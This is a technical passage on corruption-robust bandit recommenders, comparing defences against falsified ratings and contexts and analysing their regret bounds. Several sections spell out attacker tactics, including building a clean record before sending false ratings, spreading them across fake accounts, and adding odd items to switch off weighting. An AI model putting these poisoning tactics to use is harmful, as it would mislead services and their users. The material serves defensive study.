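### Honest ratings of new items lose theirs

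A recommender's stock changes constantly, so much of its most useful feedback concerns items with few ratings. Suppose the comedy's estimated average has settled at 0.6 and the western, with a true average of 0.3, is new. An unweighted learner with $\beta=1$ stops recommending the western after 8 honest ratings, while CW-OFUL with $\alpha=0.2$ needs 21. New films still get recommended under this weighting because their bonuses stay large, but viewers are shown bad ones more often, even if nobody attacks the service.

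### Whoever controls the contexts influences the weights

An attacker who changes the features recorded with a rating can make that rating look more or less trustworthy. A new film's rating recorded under a familiar film's features gets full weight and changes the familiar film's estimate, while the learner discounts honest ratings recorded under unfamiliar features.

We

ights also can't undo the context attack of Garcelon and colleagues. If the attacker doubles the drama's context every time, all its ratings fit the same false coefficient, and the estimate approaches that value however the learner weighs them. Qi and colleagues scale every context to length 1, which prevents this version of the attack, but an attacker can still change a context's direction.

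Another weakness of R-NeuralUCB is that its weights depend on the whole candidate pool. With a fixed $\alpha$, adding a familiar film lowers $q$ and therefore the weights for every other candidate. In the example above, the comedy's rating has a weight of 0.31 when the drama is in the pool, but it would have a weight of 0.55 if the pool contained only the comedy and less familiar films. Someone who can add items to the pool can therefore reduce the weight given to honest ratings.

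The theoretical version adjusts $\alpha$ in each round so that the smallest weight is exactly $\kappa^2$. Then $q$ cancels out, and the weights become

$$w_i^{(\tau)}=\min\left\{1,\ \kappa^2\,\frac{\max_{j,\sigma}s_\sigma v_j}{s_\tau v_i}\right\},$$

where the maximum covers all candidates $j$ and past ratings $\sigma$. This reverses the weakness. An unfamiliar item increases the maximum and raises everyone else's weights. If all genuine candidates have an uncertainty of at most 0.1 and someone adds a strange item with an uncertainty of 1, the other weights rise at least tenfold, up to the limit of 1. With $\kappa=0.5$, no weight was below 0.25 before, so every past rating now counts in full for every genuine candidate. One odd item in the pool has switched off the discount for that round, and the attacker didn't have to falsify a rating or get the item shown.

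## Defences that remove or bypass suspect feedback

Uncertainty weights limit the influence of false ratings but don't remove them. Other defences drop films more cautiously, discard old data, compare viewers with each other, or pay for ratings that nobody could have falsified. Each needs something that a service may not have, such as a fixed catalogue or an estimate of the corruption level $C$.

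### Elimination with wider intervals

An elimination learner shows all its films in turn. It drops a film for good once the film's confidence interval, the range of plausible true averages, lies entirely below another film's. Lykouris and colleagues widen each interval on both sides to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{C}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of ratings of that film, $K$ the number of films and $\delta$ the accepted probability of error. The square root allows for noise. False changes that add up to $C$ can move an average of $n$ ratings by at most $C/n$, so the wider interval still contains the true average, and the learner keeps the best film.

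In the three-film example, with a million rounds and $\delta=0.05$, an attacker needs 207 false zeros to make the ordinary learner drop the drama. These zeros change the rewards by a total of 166. A learner that uses $C=166$ keeps the drama, but even if nobody attacks, it takes about 1,280 showings to drop the western, compared with 298 for the ordinary learner.

Lykouris and colleagues avoid having to know $C$ by running about $\log_2 T$ copies of the learner in parallel, on random levels like those Zhao and colleagues later used. Each level keeps its own averages and list of films. When a level drops a film, all faster levels must drop it too, so slower levels, which receive less corruption, can correct the faster ones. If a level has no films left, the learner shows one from the fastest level that still has some.

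With the 1,000 units of corruption from the earlier example, the proof relies on level 10. That level gets only about 980 ratings in a million rounds, which is too few even to rule out the western, since that takes about 520 ratings of each film. In practice, a faster level would probably make the correction. At these settings, each level's intervals allow for about 22 units of corruption. Level 6 receives about 16 units on average and can tell the drama from the comedy after roughly 370,000 rounds.

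BARBAR, an algorithm by Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), never drops a film permanently. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents a variant with the same structure. At the end of each epoch, the learner uses only that epoch's ratings to estimate the gap between each film and the best one. In the next epoch, it shows each film with probability proportional to $1/\text{gap}^2$. A minimum gap, which halves every epoch, prevents any film from being shown in every round.

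If the minimum gap is 1/8 and the estimated gaps are 1/8 for the drama, 0.2 for the comedy and 0.5 for the western, their shares of the showings are 69%, 27% and 4%. If an attacker changes all the drama's ratings in one epoch to zero, its share falls to about 4% in the next epoch. Those showings still produce a new estimate that the old zeros don't affect, so the attacker has to falsify the new ratings as well to keep the share low. However, the epochs are long. With the constants in Rangi and colleagues' version, the algorithm shows each film about 9,400 times in the first epoch.

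Neither the random levels nor BARBAR's random choice helps against an attacker who sees the learner's choice first. Bogunovic and colleagues designed Robust Phase Elimination for this attacker. It uses one set of coefficients for all items and repeats these steps:

1. Decide how to divide the phase's showings among the remaining films so that the largest uncertainty about any of them is as small as possible.
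2. Show each selected film that many times, but never fewer than a set minimum.
3. Average each film's ratings and fit the coefficients to this phase's averages only.
4. Drop every film whose estimate trails the best by more than a margin for noise and corruption.
5. Double the planned length of the phase.

The minimum in step 2 keeps a few false ratings from dominating the average of a film with few showings. If the service knows $C$, it uses that number in the margin. Otherwise the algorithm follows a schedule that allows for more corruption in early phases than in late ones, but never for more than $\sqrt T/(m_0\log_2 T)$ units, where $m_0=4d(\log\log d+18)$ and $d$ is the number of features. With five features and a million rounds, this limit is 0.14 units, which is less than the corruption from one false zero for the drama. The version for unknown $C$ therefore needs a far longer horizon,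 or smaller constants than the proof uses.

### Why elimination needs a fixed catalogue

Suppose two viewers take turns. The first would rate the drama 0.9 and the comedy 0.4, and the second would rate them 0.3 and 0.7. Over both viewers the drama averages 0.6 and the comedy 0.55, so an elimination learner eventually drops the comedy, and the second viewer then loses 0.4 on every visit. Separate lists for each viewer would avoid this, but then the learner couldn't use one viewer's ratings to help another.

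Robust Phase Elimination uses features, but it has to show items with exactly the same features many times in a phase. *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack, 2022) gives this as the reason the algorithm doesn't work when features change between rounds. A film's context in a recommender includes the viewer's history, so step 3 would average ratings from different contexts. A film that arrives in the middle of a phase also isn't in that phase's plan.

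*Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) extends the parallel levels to infinitely many arms. Each level keeps or drops whole regions of similar arms, and the learner may show any arm in the region it selects. This helps with a very large catalogue, but the method assumes that a region's rewards stay the same from round to round and that the attacker doesn't know the current choice.

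### Greedy choice among diverse contexts

Bogunovic and colleagues also study a learner with no defence. It fits one set of coefficients by ordinary least squares and shows the item with the highest estimate, without a bonus, weights or knowledge of $C$. It can still recover from false ratings if the contexts vary enough.

Without the ridge penalty, the coefficient shift that He and colleagues calculated is $\left(\sum x_ix_i^\top\right)^{-1}\sum x_ic_i$. If every context has length at most 1, $\sum x_ic_i$ has length at most $C$. If the smallest eigenvalue of $\sum x_ix_i^\top$ also grows like $\lambda_0 t$, the shift after $t$ rounds is at most about $C/(\lambda_0 t)$, because honest ratings dilute the false ones in every direction, whichever items the learner shows. With $C=10$ and $\lambda_0=0.05$, this bound is 0.2 after 1,000 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000.

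The eigenvalue grows like this only if the contexts that the learner selects still vary in all directions. Bogunovic and colleagues assume that each context is a base vector $\mu$ plus a random part $\xi$. An adversary may choose the base vectors but not the random parts. For a context $a=\mu+\xi$ and any estimate $\hat\theta$ that the learner might hold, they require

$$\lambda_{\min}\left(\mathbb E\left[aa^\top \mid \hat\theta^\top\xi\ge \hat b\right]\right)\ge\lambda_0,$$

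where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue and the threshold $\hat b$ is not too large. The condition restricts attention to random parts that make the item look good to the learner, since a greedy learner mostly sees ratings of such items.

The first section's example lacks this variety. Each film has its own coefficient there, so ratings of the comedy can't correct the drama's estimate.

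Ding and colleagues object that the condition rarely holds, because the contexts of chosen items are a biased sample, but the definition already allows for that bias. The condition does fail if some feature never varies independently of the others, which is often true of yes-or-no features such as genre. More features also weaken the protection, because contexts of length at most 1 force $\lambda_0\le1/d$. With 50 features, the limit on the error is therefore at least $50C/t$.

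### How RobustBandit works without knowing the budget

RobustBandit, by Ding and colleagues, starts from LinUCB. If the service knew the corruption level, it could enlarge the exploration constant to cover false feedback, as CW-OFUL does, here from $\beta_t$ to $\beta_t+\gamma_tC$, where

$$\gamma_t=\sqrt{\sum_{s<t}\tilde x_s^\top\tilde V_s^{-1}\tilde x_s}$$

is the root of the summed squared uncertainties of past choices. Here $\tilde x_s$ is the context as the learner recorded it, and $\tilde V_s$ is LinUCB's matrix computed from those records.

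For an unknown $C$, RobustBandit treats the possible values as the arms of another bandit:

1. It lists the candidates 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the largest total an attacker could spend.
2. It divides the $T$ rounds into epochs of $H$ rounds.
3. At the start of each epoch, an algorithm called EXP3 draws one candidate at random, with higher probability for candidates that have earned more. Like Exp4, EXP3 doesn't assume that rewards follow a fixed pattern.
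4. LinUCB starts again with no data and runs for the epoch with a bonus based on that candidate.
5. EXP3 receives the epoch's total recorded reward and updates the candidate's weight.

The algorithm learns from the recorded rewards how much extra exploration is useful, without estimating $C$. Restarting LinUCB at the end of each epoch also removes the effect of that epoch's false ratings, though it discards the honest ratings too.

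With 20 items, 10 features and a million rounds, the list has 28 candidates. Ding and colleagues suggest an epoch length $H$ of order $d\sqrt T$. If $H$ is 10,000, there are only 100 epochs, and EXP3's formula makes 74% of the draws uniformly random throughout. Many of those draws waste an epoch. For example, with a candidate of 100, LinUCB's bonus is still around 30 after 10,000 rounds, while rewards lie between 0 and 1, so LinUCB chooses almost entirely by uncertainty. Ding and colleagues also propose a version that keeps its data and draws a new candidate every round, but they have no proof for it.

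An attacker can also try to mislead EXP3, since it learns from recorded rewards, but this takes a comparatively large amount of corruption. In an epoch of 10,000 rounds, 100 units of corruption change the average reward by only 0.01.

### Why the same bonus covers altered contexts

Suppose an attacker replaces the true context $x$ with $\tilde x=x+e$, and the viewer rates the item honestly. For linear rewards,

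$$r=x^\top\theta+\text{noise}=\tilde x^\top\theta-e^\top\theta+\text{noise}.$$

The learner's record is therefore the same as if the context had been $\tilde x$ and someone had changed the reward by $-e^\top\theta$. If $\theta$ has length at most 1, this change is no larger than the length of $e$. For example, if the drama's only feature is 0.5 and its coefficient is 0.8, the honest reward is 0.4. Increasing the recorded feature by 0.5, to 1, makes the expected reward 0.8, so the honest 0.4 acts like a rating that someone lowered by 0.4.

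RobustBandit can therefore use the same enlarged bonus against both attacks, without identifying which one is occurring. False contexts do one more kind of harm, because the learner uses them to choose the current item. Ding and colleagues show that this adds at most $C$ to the regret when the service knows an upper bound on $C$. They measure a context attack's size as the total length of its changes to all items' contexts, and require false contexts to stay within the normal maximum length.

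The protection applies to attacks whose total corruption is small. Shifting one item's context by 0.1 in every round adds up to 100,000 units over a million rounds. The argument also depends on linear rewards. If the reward function is steep, a small change in a feature can mean a large change in the reward.

### Comparing a viewer with similar viewers

A service that knows which account sent each rating can look for suspicious accounts. In *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an algorithm called RCLUB-WCU groups users with similar tastes, and a second, OCCUD, looks within each group for users whose feedback doesn't fit.

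RCLUB-WCU starts with a graph that links every user to every other. It estimates each user's preferences with uncertainty weights and deletes the link between two users when their estimates differ by more than a threshold. Users who remain connected form a cluster, and the learner recommends from their pooled ratings. OCCUD then estimates each user's preferences again without weights, and flags any user whose unweighted estimate is too far from their cluster's weighted estimate.

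With a single feature that always equals 1, OCCUD flags a user when the difference exceeds

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1+n/\lambda)+2\log(1/\delta)}+\sqrt\lambda}{\sqrt{n+\lambda}}+\frac{\sqrt{\log(1+N/\lambda)+2\log(1/\delta)}+\sqrt\lambda+\alpha C}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

The user has $n$ ratings, the whole cluster has $N$, and $M$ is the cluster's total weight plus $\lambda$. The first term allows for error in the user's estimate and the second for error in the cluster's.

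Suppose 100 viewers form a correct cluster and rate equally often. Each would honestly rate every film 0.8, but one of them sometimes sends zeros. Let $\lambda=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $C=400$, which allows up to 500 false zeros. Under the theory, the weight threshold $\alpha$ is then 0.005.

| Suspect viewer's ratings | Ordinary estimate | Distance from cluster | Threshold | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
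| 500 honest and 500 false, mixed | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | Yes |
| 700 honest and 300 false, mixed | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.36 | No |
| 1,000 honest, then 500 false | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.28 | No |

A viewer who sent only zeros would be flagged after about 270 of them. The viewer in the last row, who first builds a good record, can then use the entire corruption budget without crossing the threshold. The weights also help this viewer, because at these settings the first false zero after 1,000 honest ratings counts about 3.5 times as much as a new account's first rating.

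Attackers can also spread false ratings over many accounts. In this example, an account would need about 25 ratings before OCCUD could flag it, even if the cluster's estimate were perfect, but the five accounts that hid the drama in the fake-account example sent only one rating each. If fake accounts make up most of a cluster, they also determine the estimate that OCCUD uses as its standard.

Wang and colleagues prove that, once the clusters are correct, a user flagged by OCCUD is corrupt with high probability, but not that OCCUD will flag any given corrupt user. The proof also assumes that everyone in a cluster has exactly the same preferences. The flagging threshold shrinks as ratings accumulate, so an honest user with slightly unusual taste would eventually cross it unless RCLUB-WCU had moved them to another cluster.

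The rule for deleting links may make this harder. Its threshold is a tuning constant times a sum that includes $\alpha C$, which doesn't shrink with more data. With 50 features and the theory's $\alpha$, that term is about 8, yet two users' preference vectors can differ by at most 2. The tuning constant therefore has to be small, but a small constant also reduces the allowance for noise.

OCCUD flags suspicious users but doesn't remove their ratings from the learner. A service would have to decide separately whether to delete a flagged account's past ratings, including the honest ones.

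### Paying for verified ratings

Rangi and colleagues let the learner pay for an audit or a secure channel that reveals the true reward in rounds of its choice. Their simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC, verifies every rating until it has identified the best arm with an error probability of $1/T$. It then shows that arm in all remaining rounds and ignores further feedback, so later falsification has no effect. Secure-ETC verifies on the order of $\sum_i\log T/\Delta_i^2$ ratings, where $\Delta_i$ is arm $i$'s gap to the best. For the three films and a million rounds, this sum is about 400, leaving out constant factors.

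Secure-ETC needs no information about the attacker, but it can't adapt if tastes change after it commits. There is also a small probability that its exploration lasts until the final round. Secure-UCB avoids that problem by mixing exploration and verification throughout the run.

If the service can afford only $B$ verifications, Secure-BARBAR divides them equally among the arms and uses them on each arm's earliest showings. It then limits how far an epoch's average may move from the average of the verified ratings. With $n_B$ verified ratings per arm, the permitted distance is

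$$\frac{\text{previous gap}}{16}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\beta)}{2n_B}},$$

where $\beta$ is the accepted probability of error. Suppose $\beta=0.05$, the drama's previous gap is 1/8, and its verified average is 0.8. With 100 verified ratings, an epoch of false zeros lowers the drama's estimate only to 0.66, which is still above the comedy's honest 0.60. With 25, the estimate can fall to 0.52 and the comedy moves ahead.

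Secure-BARBAR's guarantee covers only attackers who decide how to corrupt the feedback before the algorithm chooses an action. Rangi and colleagues outline a way to defend against stronger attackers by adding verified ratings to Robust Phase Elimination, but this method requires knowing the corruption budget $C$.

All these algorithms assume that each arm has the same average reward for everybody. In a contextual recommender, a verified rating from one viewer may not show what another would think. The kind of verification needed also depends on the attack. A secure channel recovers the true rating if someone changed it in transit, but it delivers a fake account's rating of zero unchanged. To catch fake accounts, the service has to verify that each account belongs to a real viewer.

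### What each design needs, and its use with neural networks

| Design | What the service needs | Does the guarantee allow an attacker who sees the choice first? |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel elimination, BARBAR | Fixed arms | No |
| Robust Phase Elimination | Fixed features; $C$ or a very long horizon | Yes |
| Greedy choice | Random variation in every feature direction | Yes |
| RobustBandit | Linear rewards and limits on reward and context size | Yes |
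| RCLUB-WCU with OCCUD | User identities, clusters of identical tastes, $C$ or a guess at it | Yes |
| Secure-ETC, Secure-UCB | As many verified rewards as the algorithm requests | Yes |
| Secure-BARBAR | A fixed number of verified rewards | No |

None of the algorithms in the table uses a neural network. The robust neural learners of Qi and colleagues rely on uncertainty weights instead.

RobustBandit would be the easiest to adapt to a neural network, because EXP3 only sets how much to enlarge a bonus, and NeuralUCB has a bonus of the same form. However, each restart would discard all the network's training data, and the argument about altered contexts would hold only if there were a limit on how steeply rewards change with the features.

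OCCUD compares coefficient vectors. This comparison has no direct equivalent for neural networks, because two networks with different weights can make the same predictions. A neural version could compare predicted ratings for a common set of films instead, but it would need a new threshold.

The greedy result doesn't carry over to NeuralUCB's gradient features. A network usually has more weights than the learner has rounds, so some directions in the space of gradients have no data. The smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix is therefore zero, which makes the bound on the damage from false ratings infinite.

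## What the theorems guarantee and what they assume

The regret bounds for these defences are the sum of the regret that noise would cause without corruption and a term that grows with the corruption level $C$. The bounds differ in how fast that term grows and in whether the learner must know $C$ beforehand.

### Bounds for linear, kernel and neural learners

The table combines bounds listed by He et al. and Qi et al. with Ye et al.'s result for general reward functions. It omits constant and logarithmic factors.

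| Learner | Rewards | Is $C$ known? | Regret bound | Bound reaches order $T$ when $C$ is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, enlarged bonus | Linear | Yes | $d\sqrt T+dC\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Robust OFUL | Linear | Yes | $d\sqrt T+C_r$ | $T$, if no change exceeds 1 |
| CW-OFUL | Linear | Yes | $d\sqrt T+dC$ | $T$ |
| CW-OFUL with a guess of $\sqrt T$ | Linear | No | $d\sqrt T$ if $C\le\sqrt T$, otherwise $T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
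| CW-OFUL inside COBE | Linear | No | $d\sqrt T+dC'$ | $T$, measured by $C'$ |
| Fast-slow GP-UCB | Kernel | No | $\tilde d\sqrt T+C\tilde d\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| RGB-PE | Kernel | Yes | $\tilde d\sqrt T+C\tilde d^{3/2}$ | $T$ |
| Ye and colleagues | General class | Yes | $\sqrt{TE\log N}+CE$ | $T$ |
| NeuralUCB, enlarged bonus | Arbitrary | Yes | $\tilde d\sqrt T+C\sqrt{\tilde dT}$ | $\sqrt T$ |
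| NeuralUCB-WGD | Arbitrary | Yes | $\tilde d\sqrt T+C\tilde d^{3/2}$ | $T$ |
| R-NeuralUCB | Arbitrary | No | $\tilde d\sqrt T/\kappa+C\tilde d\kappa^2/\beta$ | Depends on $\beta$ |

Here, $d$ is the number of features. A kernel learner uses a fixed function to measure how similar contexts are, and assumes that similar contexts earn similar rewards. In the rows for kernel learners, $\tilde d$ is the information gain, which plays the same role as the effective dimension for a neural learner. In the row for Ye and colleagues, $E$ is the eluder dimension and $N$ is the number of functions needed to closely approximate every function in the class.

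The last column treats all these dimensions as fixed. Once a bound reaches order $T$, it guarantees nothing. With 10 features, 10,000 rounds and 50 units of corruption, the first row's bound is 51,000 and CW-OFUL's is 1,500. Both figures leave out constants, so they are useful mainly for comparison.

Robust OFUL measures corruption differently, by $C_r=\sqrt{T\sum_t c_t^2}$, which depends on how the attacker spreads the changes. Over 10,000 rounds, 100 changes of size 1 and 10,000 changes of size 0.01 both give an ordinary corruption level of 100, but $C_r$ is 1,000 in the first case and 100 in the second.

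### Why corruption multiplies the square root of T

The bound for plain NeuralUCB comes from an appendix by Qi and colleagues, who obtain it in the same way as the bound for an unweighted linear learner:

1. The learner's score for each film must be at least the film's true expected reward. If it is, the regret in a round is at most twice the exploration bonus of the film shown.
2. The bonus is a factor $\gamma$ times the uncertainty $u_t$. Without corruption, $\gamma$ is of order $\sqrt{\tilde d}$. False ratings can shift the estimates further, so $\gamma$ has to grow by about $CL/\sqrt\lambda$, where $L$ is the number of layers.
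3. The squared uncertainties add up to at most order $\tilde d$ over the whole run, so the uncertainties themselves add up to at most $\sqrt{T\tilde d}$.
4. Multiplying the two gives $\tilde d\sqrt T+CL\sqrt{\tilde dT/\lambda}$.

The enlarged bonus applies in every round, including those after the false ratings have stopped, which is why $C$ multiplies $\sqrt T$. With $\tilde d=10$, two layers, $\lambda=1$ and 10,000 rounds, each unit of corruption adds 632 to the bound, so 15 units are enough to make the bound useless.

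Step 2 requires knowing $C$. The bound doesn't cover NeuralUCB with its usual bonus.

Ye and colleagues explain the factor similarly for general reward functions. Without weights, the square of the learner's confidence radius (the counterpart of $\gamma$) has to grow by an amount of order $C$, and they give the resulting regret as $C\sqrt T$. But a radius of order $\sqrt C$ would by itself lead to a smaller regret, $\sqrt{CT}$, so part of the factor may come from a loose estimate. With $C = 25$ and $T = 10{,}000$, $C\sqrt T$ is 2,500 and $\sqrt{CT}$ is 500.

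Uncertainty weights with a threshold of $\alpha$ limit the shift in step 2 to $\alpha C$, but discounted rounds add uncertainty of up to $d/\alpha$. For CW-OFUL, leaving out constants and logarithms, the product becomes

$$\left(\sqrt d+\alpha C\right)\left(\sqrt{dT}+\frac d\alpha\right)=d\sqrt T+\alpha C\sqrt{dT}+\frac{d^{3/2}}\alpha+dC.$$

With $d=10$, $T=10{,}000$ and $C=50$, three thresholds give these values:

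| Threshold $\alpha$ | $d\sqrt T$ | $\alpha C\sqrt{dT}$ | $d^{3/2}/\alpha$ | $dC$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 15,800 | 32 | 500 | 17,300 |
| 0.063 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 160 | 3,160 | 500 | 4,800 |

The middle row uses $\alpha=\sqrt d/C$, which is essentially what He and colleagues chose. This value turns $\alpha C\sqrt{dT}$ into $d\sqrt T$, so $C$ no longer multiplies $\sqrt T$.

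The same product explains why NeuralUCB-WGD's corruption term has $\tilde d^{3/2}$ rather than $\tilde d$. Its theory sets $\alpha=1/C$, so $\sqrt{\tilde d}$ is multiplied by $\tilde dC$. A threshold of $\sqrt{\tilde d}/C$ would give $C\tilde d$ if the rest of the proof still held, but the learner would need to know the effective dimension in advance.

### What any learner loses when it knows C

Two lower bounds cited by He and colleagues show that CW-OFUL's guarantee for known $C$ is nearly the best possible. Even without an attacker, noise causes every algorithm to incur regret of order $d\sqrt T$ on some linear problem. The second bound, from Bogunovic and colleagues, shows that when there is an attacker, every algorithm that knows $C$ incurs regret of order $dC$ on some problem with probability at least one half.

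To illustrate the $dC$ result, suppose there are ten films, each with its own feature. Nine have a true rating of 0.5 and one, chosen at random, has 0.75, with no noise. The attacker can change ratings by a total of $C=40$, which is enough to lower the best film's rating by 0.25 the first 160 times the learner shows it. Until then, all ten films look identical. A learner that knows $C=40$ can therefore rule out a film only after showing it more than 160 times. With probability one half, it has to rule out at least five of the worse films before it finds the best one. That takes at least 800 showings and loses at least 200 in total rating, which is $dC/2$. If the learner instead settles for one of the worse films, it loses even more over 10,000 rounds.

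The noise bound concerns problems where good and bad items are hard to tell apart. If the best item leads every worse one by at least $\Delta$ in every round, He et al. prove that CW-OFUL with known $C$ has regret of order $d^2/\Delta+dC$. For ten features and a lead of 0.1, this is $1{,}000+10C$, ignoring constants and logarithms, whether there are 10,000 rounds or a million. The corruption term is still $dC$ because a large lead doesn't prevent the attacker from hiding an item.

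### Two worlds that look the same

Not knowing $C$ is a problem because the learner must stop testing films that look poor to perform well on honest data. He et al. extend a proof by Bogunovic et al. that compares two scenarios. Suppose there are eleven films, each with its own feature, and no noise.

| | Drama | Comedy | Each of the other nine films |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A, no attacker: true reward | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
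| World B, attacker present: true reward | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| World B: recorded reward | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

In world B the comedy is the best film, but the attacker lowers its rating by 0.25 whenever the learner shows it. Suppose a learner has an expected regret of at most 100 over 10,000 rounds in world A.

1. Each showing of a film other than the drama costs 0.125 in world A, so the learner shows the other ten films at most 800 times in total on average.
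2. At least one of the ten gets no more than 80 of those showings on average. The attacker picks that film, here the comedy. By Markov's inequality, the learner shows it fewer than 160 times with probability at least one half.
3. In world B the attacker needs at most $160\times0.25=40$ units to falsify all of those showings.
4. The recorded ratings are then the same as in world A, so the learner behaves the same and rarely shows the comedy.
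5. It loses at least 0.125 in each of the other 9,840 rounds or more, for a total of at least 1,230.

In general, if an algorithm has regret at most $R_T$ on honest data, about $4R_T/(d-1)$ units of corruption can make its expected regret grow in proportion to $T$. The better the learner does without an attacker, the less corruption this takes. For the same reason, the steering attack of Jun and colleagues needed little corruption against good learners.

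To be safe against 40 units in this example, the learner would have to show each of the ten weaker-looking films more than 160 times. In world A, where nobody attacks, that adds 200 to its regret, twice the allowed amount. Giving the learner $C$ would not remove this regret, but it would determine how much testing is enough.

For a linear learner with the usual clean regret of order $d\sqrt T$, the critical corruption is of order $\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 100 units at $T=10{,}000$. If each false rating changes an honest 1 to 0, 100 units allow 100 false ratings, or 1% of the rounds. They would also allow a change of 0.1 in 10% of the rounds. Over a million rounds, the critical corruption rises to 1,000 units, but this is enough to fully falsify only 0.1% of the ratings.

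A service can make CW-OFUL tolerate more corruption by raising the assumed corruption level $\bar C$. The regret bound is $d\sqrt T+d\bar C$ as long as the true corruption stays below $\bar C$, so a higher $\bar C$ weakens the guarantee even if no attack comes. With ten features and 10,000 rounds, raising $\bar C$ from 100 to 500 raises the bound from 2,000 to 6,000. He et al. prove that no algorithm can improve on this tradeoff by more than logarithmic factors. Ye et al. use the same kind of guess for general reward functions, and they also have no guarantee when the true corruption exceeds it.

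Stronger guarantees are possible if the attacker must commit to its changes before the learner chooses. COBE, a procedure that He and colleagues cite, runs a learner designed for a known corruption level and achieves the same bound without knowing that level, with corruption measured by $C'$. This is consistent with the two-worlds argument, because an attacker who must commit beforehand in all 10,000 rounds reaches $C'=2{,}500$ instead of 40, which makes the bound $dC'$ larger than $T$.

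### R-NeuralUCB's theorem term by term

R-NeuralUCB doesn't need $C$ to compute its scores. Write $\ell=\log(1+TK/\lambda)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its regret in Theorem 5.6 of Qi and colleagues is at most of the order

$$\frac{\left(\nu\sqrt{\tilde d\,\ell-2\log\delta}+S\sqrt\lambda\right)\sqrt{T\tilde d\,\ell}}{\kappa}+\frac{C\,\tilde d\,\ell\,\kappa^2}{\beta}.$$

The *clean term*, the fraction with $1/\kappa$, is NeuralUCB's ordinary bound divided by $\kappa$. As before, $\nu$ measures the noise and $S$ the size of the reward function relative to the kernel. The factor $1/\kappa$ appears because the algorithm scales its weights in each round so that the smallest equals $\kappa^2$, and giving honest ratings less weight slows learning.

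The *corruption term* contains neither $S$ nor the noise level. It shrinks with $\kappa^2$ because lower weights reduce the effect of false ratings. Its denominator contains $\beta$, which depends on the run. Qi and colleagues define $\beta$ as the smallest value, over all rounds and past ratings, of the fraction $q/(s_\tau v)$ in R-NeuralUCB's weights, where $q$ is the smallest squared uncertainty among the candidates, $s_\tau$ is the earlier uncertainty about past film $\tau$, and $v$ is the present uncertainty about the candidate. The candidates in this definition are the film the learner shows and the film that an imaginary copy trained on honest ratings would show.

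The proof uses this copy to split each round's regret into three parts: the copy's prediction error, the difference between the two networks' estimates for the same film, and the loss from choosing a different film. The weights limit the last two parts.

The paper's introduction gives the bound as $\tilde O(\tilde d\sqrt T+C\tilde d)$, without $1/\beta$. This bound matches the theorem only if $\beta$ stays above a positive constant as $T$ grows.

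The proof also has a doubtful step. It uses $\alpha\le\kappa^2/\beta$, where $\beta$ covers only the chosen candidates, but the algorithm sets $\alpha$ by the smallest fraction among *all* candidates. In the earlier example with two candidates, the smallest fraction was 0.32 for the drama and 0.28 for the comedy. If the learner and its copy both show the drama and $\kappa=0.5$, the algorithm sets $\alpha=0.25/0.28=0.89$, which exceeds the limit used in the proof for that round, $0.25/0.32=0.78$. Taking $\beta$ over all candidates would repair the step, but it could lower $\beta$ and so make the bound weaker than the printed one.

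### The best κ depends on C

A larger $\kappa$ lowers the clean term and raises the corruption term. Leaving out logarithms and treating $\beta$ as fixed, the two are equal when

$$\frac{\tilde d\sqrt T}{\kappa}=\frac{C\tilde d\kappa^2}{\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \kappa=\left(\frac{\beta\sqrt T}{C}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Each term is then $\tilde d\,(CT/\beta)^{1/3}$. Minimising the sum exactly gives a $\kappa$ about 21% smaller and a sum about 5% smaller. If $C$ is below $\beta\sqrt T$, the formula gives a $\kappa$ above 1, so $\kappa$ should be as close to 1 as the theorem allows.

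Choosing this $\kappa$ therefore requires knowing $C$ and $\beta$, and $\beta$ is known only at the end of the run. The theorem holds for any fixed $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 and any $C$, so R-NeuralUCB still has a bound when $C$ is unknown, though not necessarily the best one. A cautious service that sets $\kappa=0.1$ multiplies the clean term by ten even if all its ratings are honest.

### How small β becomes

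An upper limit on $\beta$ follows from its definition. Suppose $\lambda=1$, each gradient has length 1 after division by $\sqrt m$, and the network is so wide that its gradients stay fixed.

1. The numerator $q$ is at most $u_t^2$, where $u_t$ is the learner's uncertainty about the film it shows in round $t$.
2. The value of $v$ for that film is at least $u_t$, because it comes from the matrix $Z^{(\kappa)}$, which counts each past showing only at the rate $\kappa^2$.
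3. The learner's uncertainty about the very first film was $s_1=1$. The fraction for that first rating is therefore at most $u_t$.
4. The squares of $u_t$ add up to at most order $\tilde d$ over the run, so $u_t$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\tilde d/T}$ in at least one round.

Thus $\beta$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\tilde d/T}$, so the corruption term in the theorem is at least of order $C\kappa^2\sqrt{\tilde dT}$. For a fixed $\kappa$, $C$ multiplies $\sqrt T$, as it did for plain NeuralUCB, although the theorem expresses this factor only through $\beta$.

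For example, if the learner shows one favourite film in nearly every round, with $T=10{,}000$ and $\kappa=0.5$, that film has $q=0.0001$ and $v=0.02$ at the end of the run, so $\beta$ is at most 0.005. Each unit of corruption then adds $50\,\tilde d$ to the bound. If the learner shows a new film in the last round, that film has $v=1$, so $\beta$ falls to 0.0001 and each unit of corruption adds $2{,}500\,\tilde d$. The repaired proof requires $\beta$ to be taken over all candidates, so the new film has this effect just by being in the pool, even if the learner doesn't show it. A recommender that keeps adding items will nearly always have such a film in its pool.

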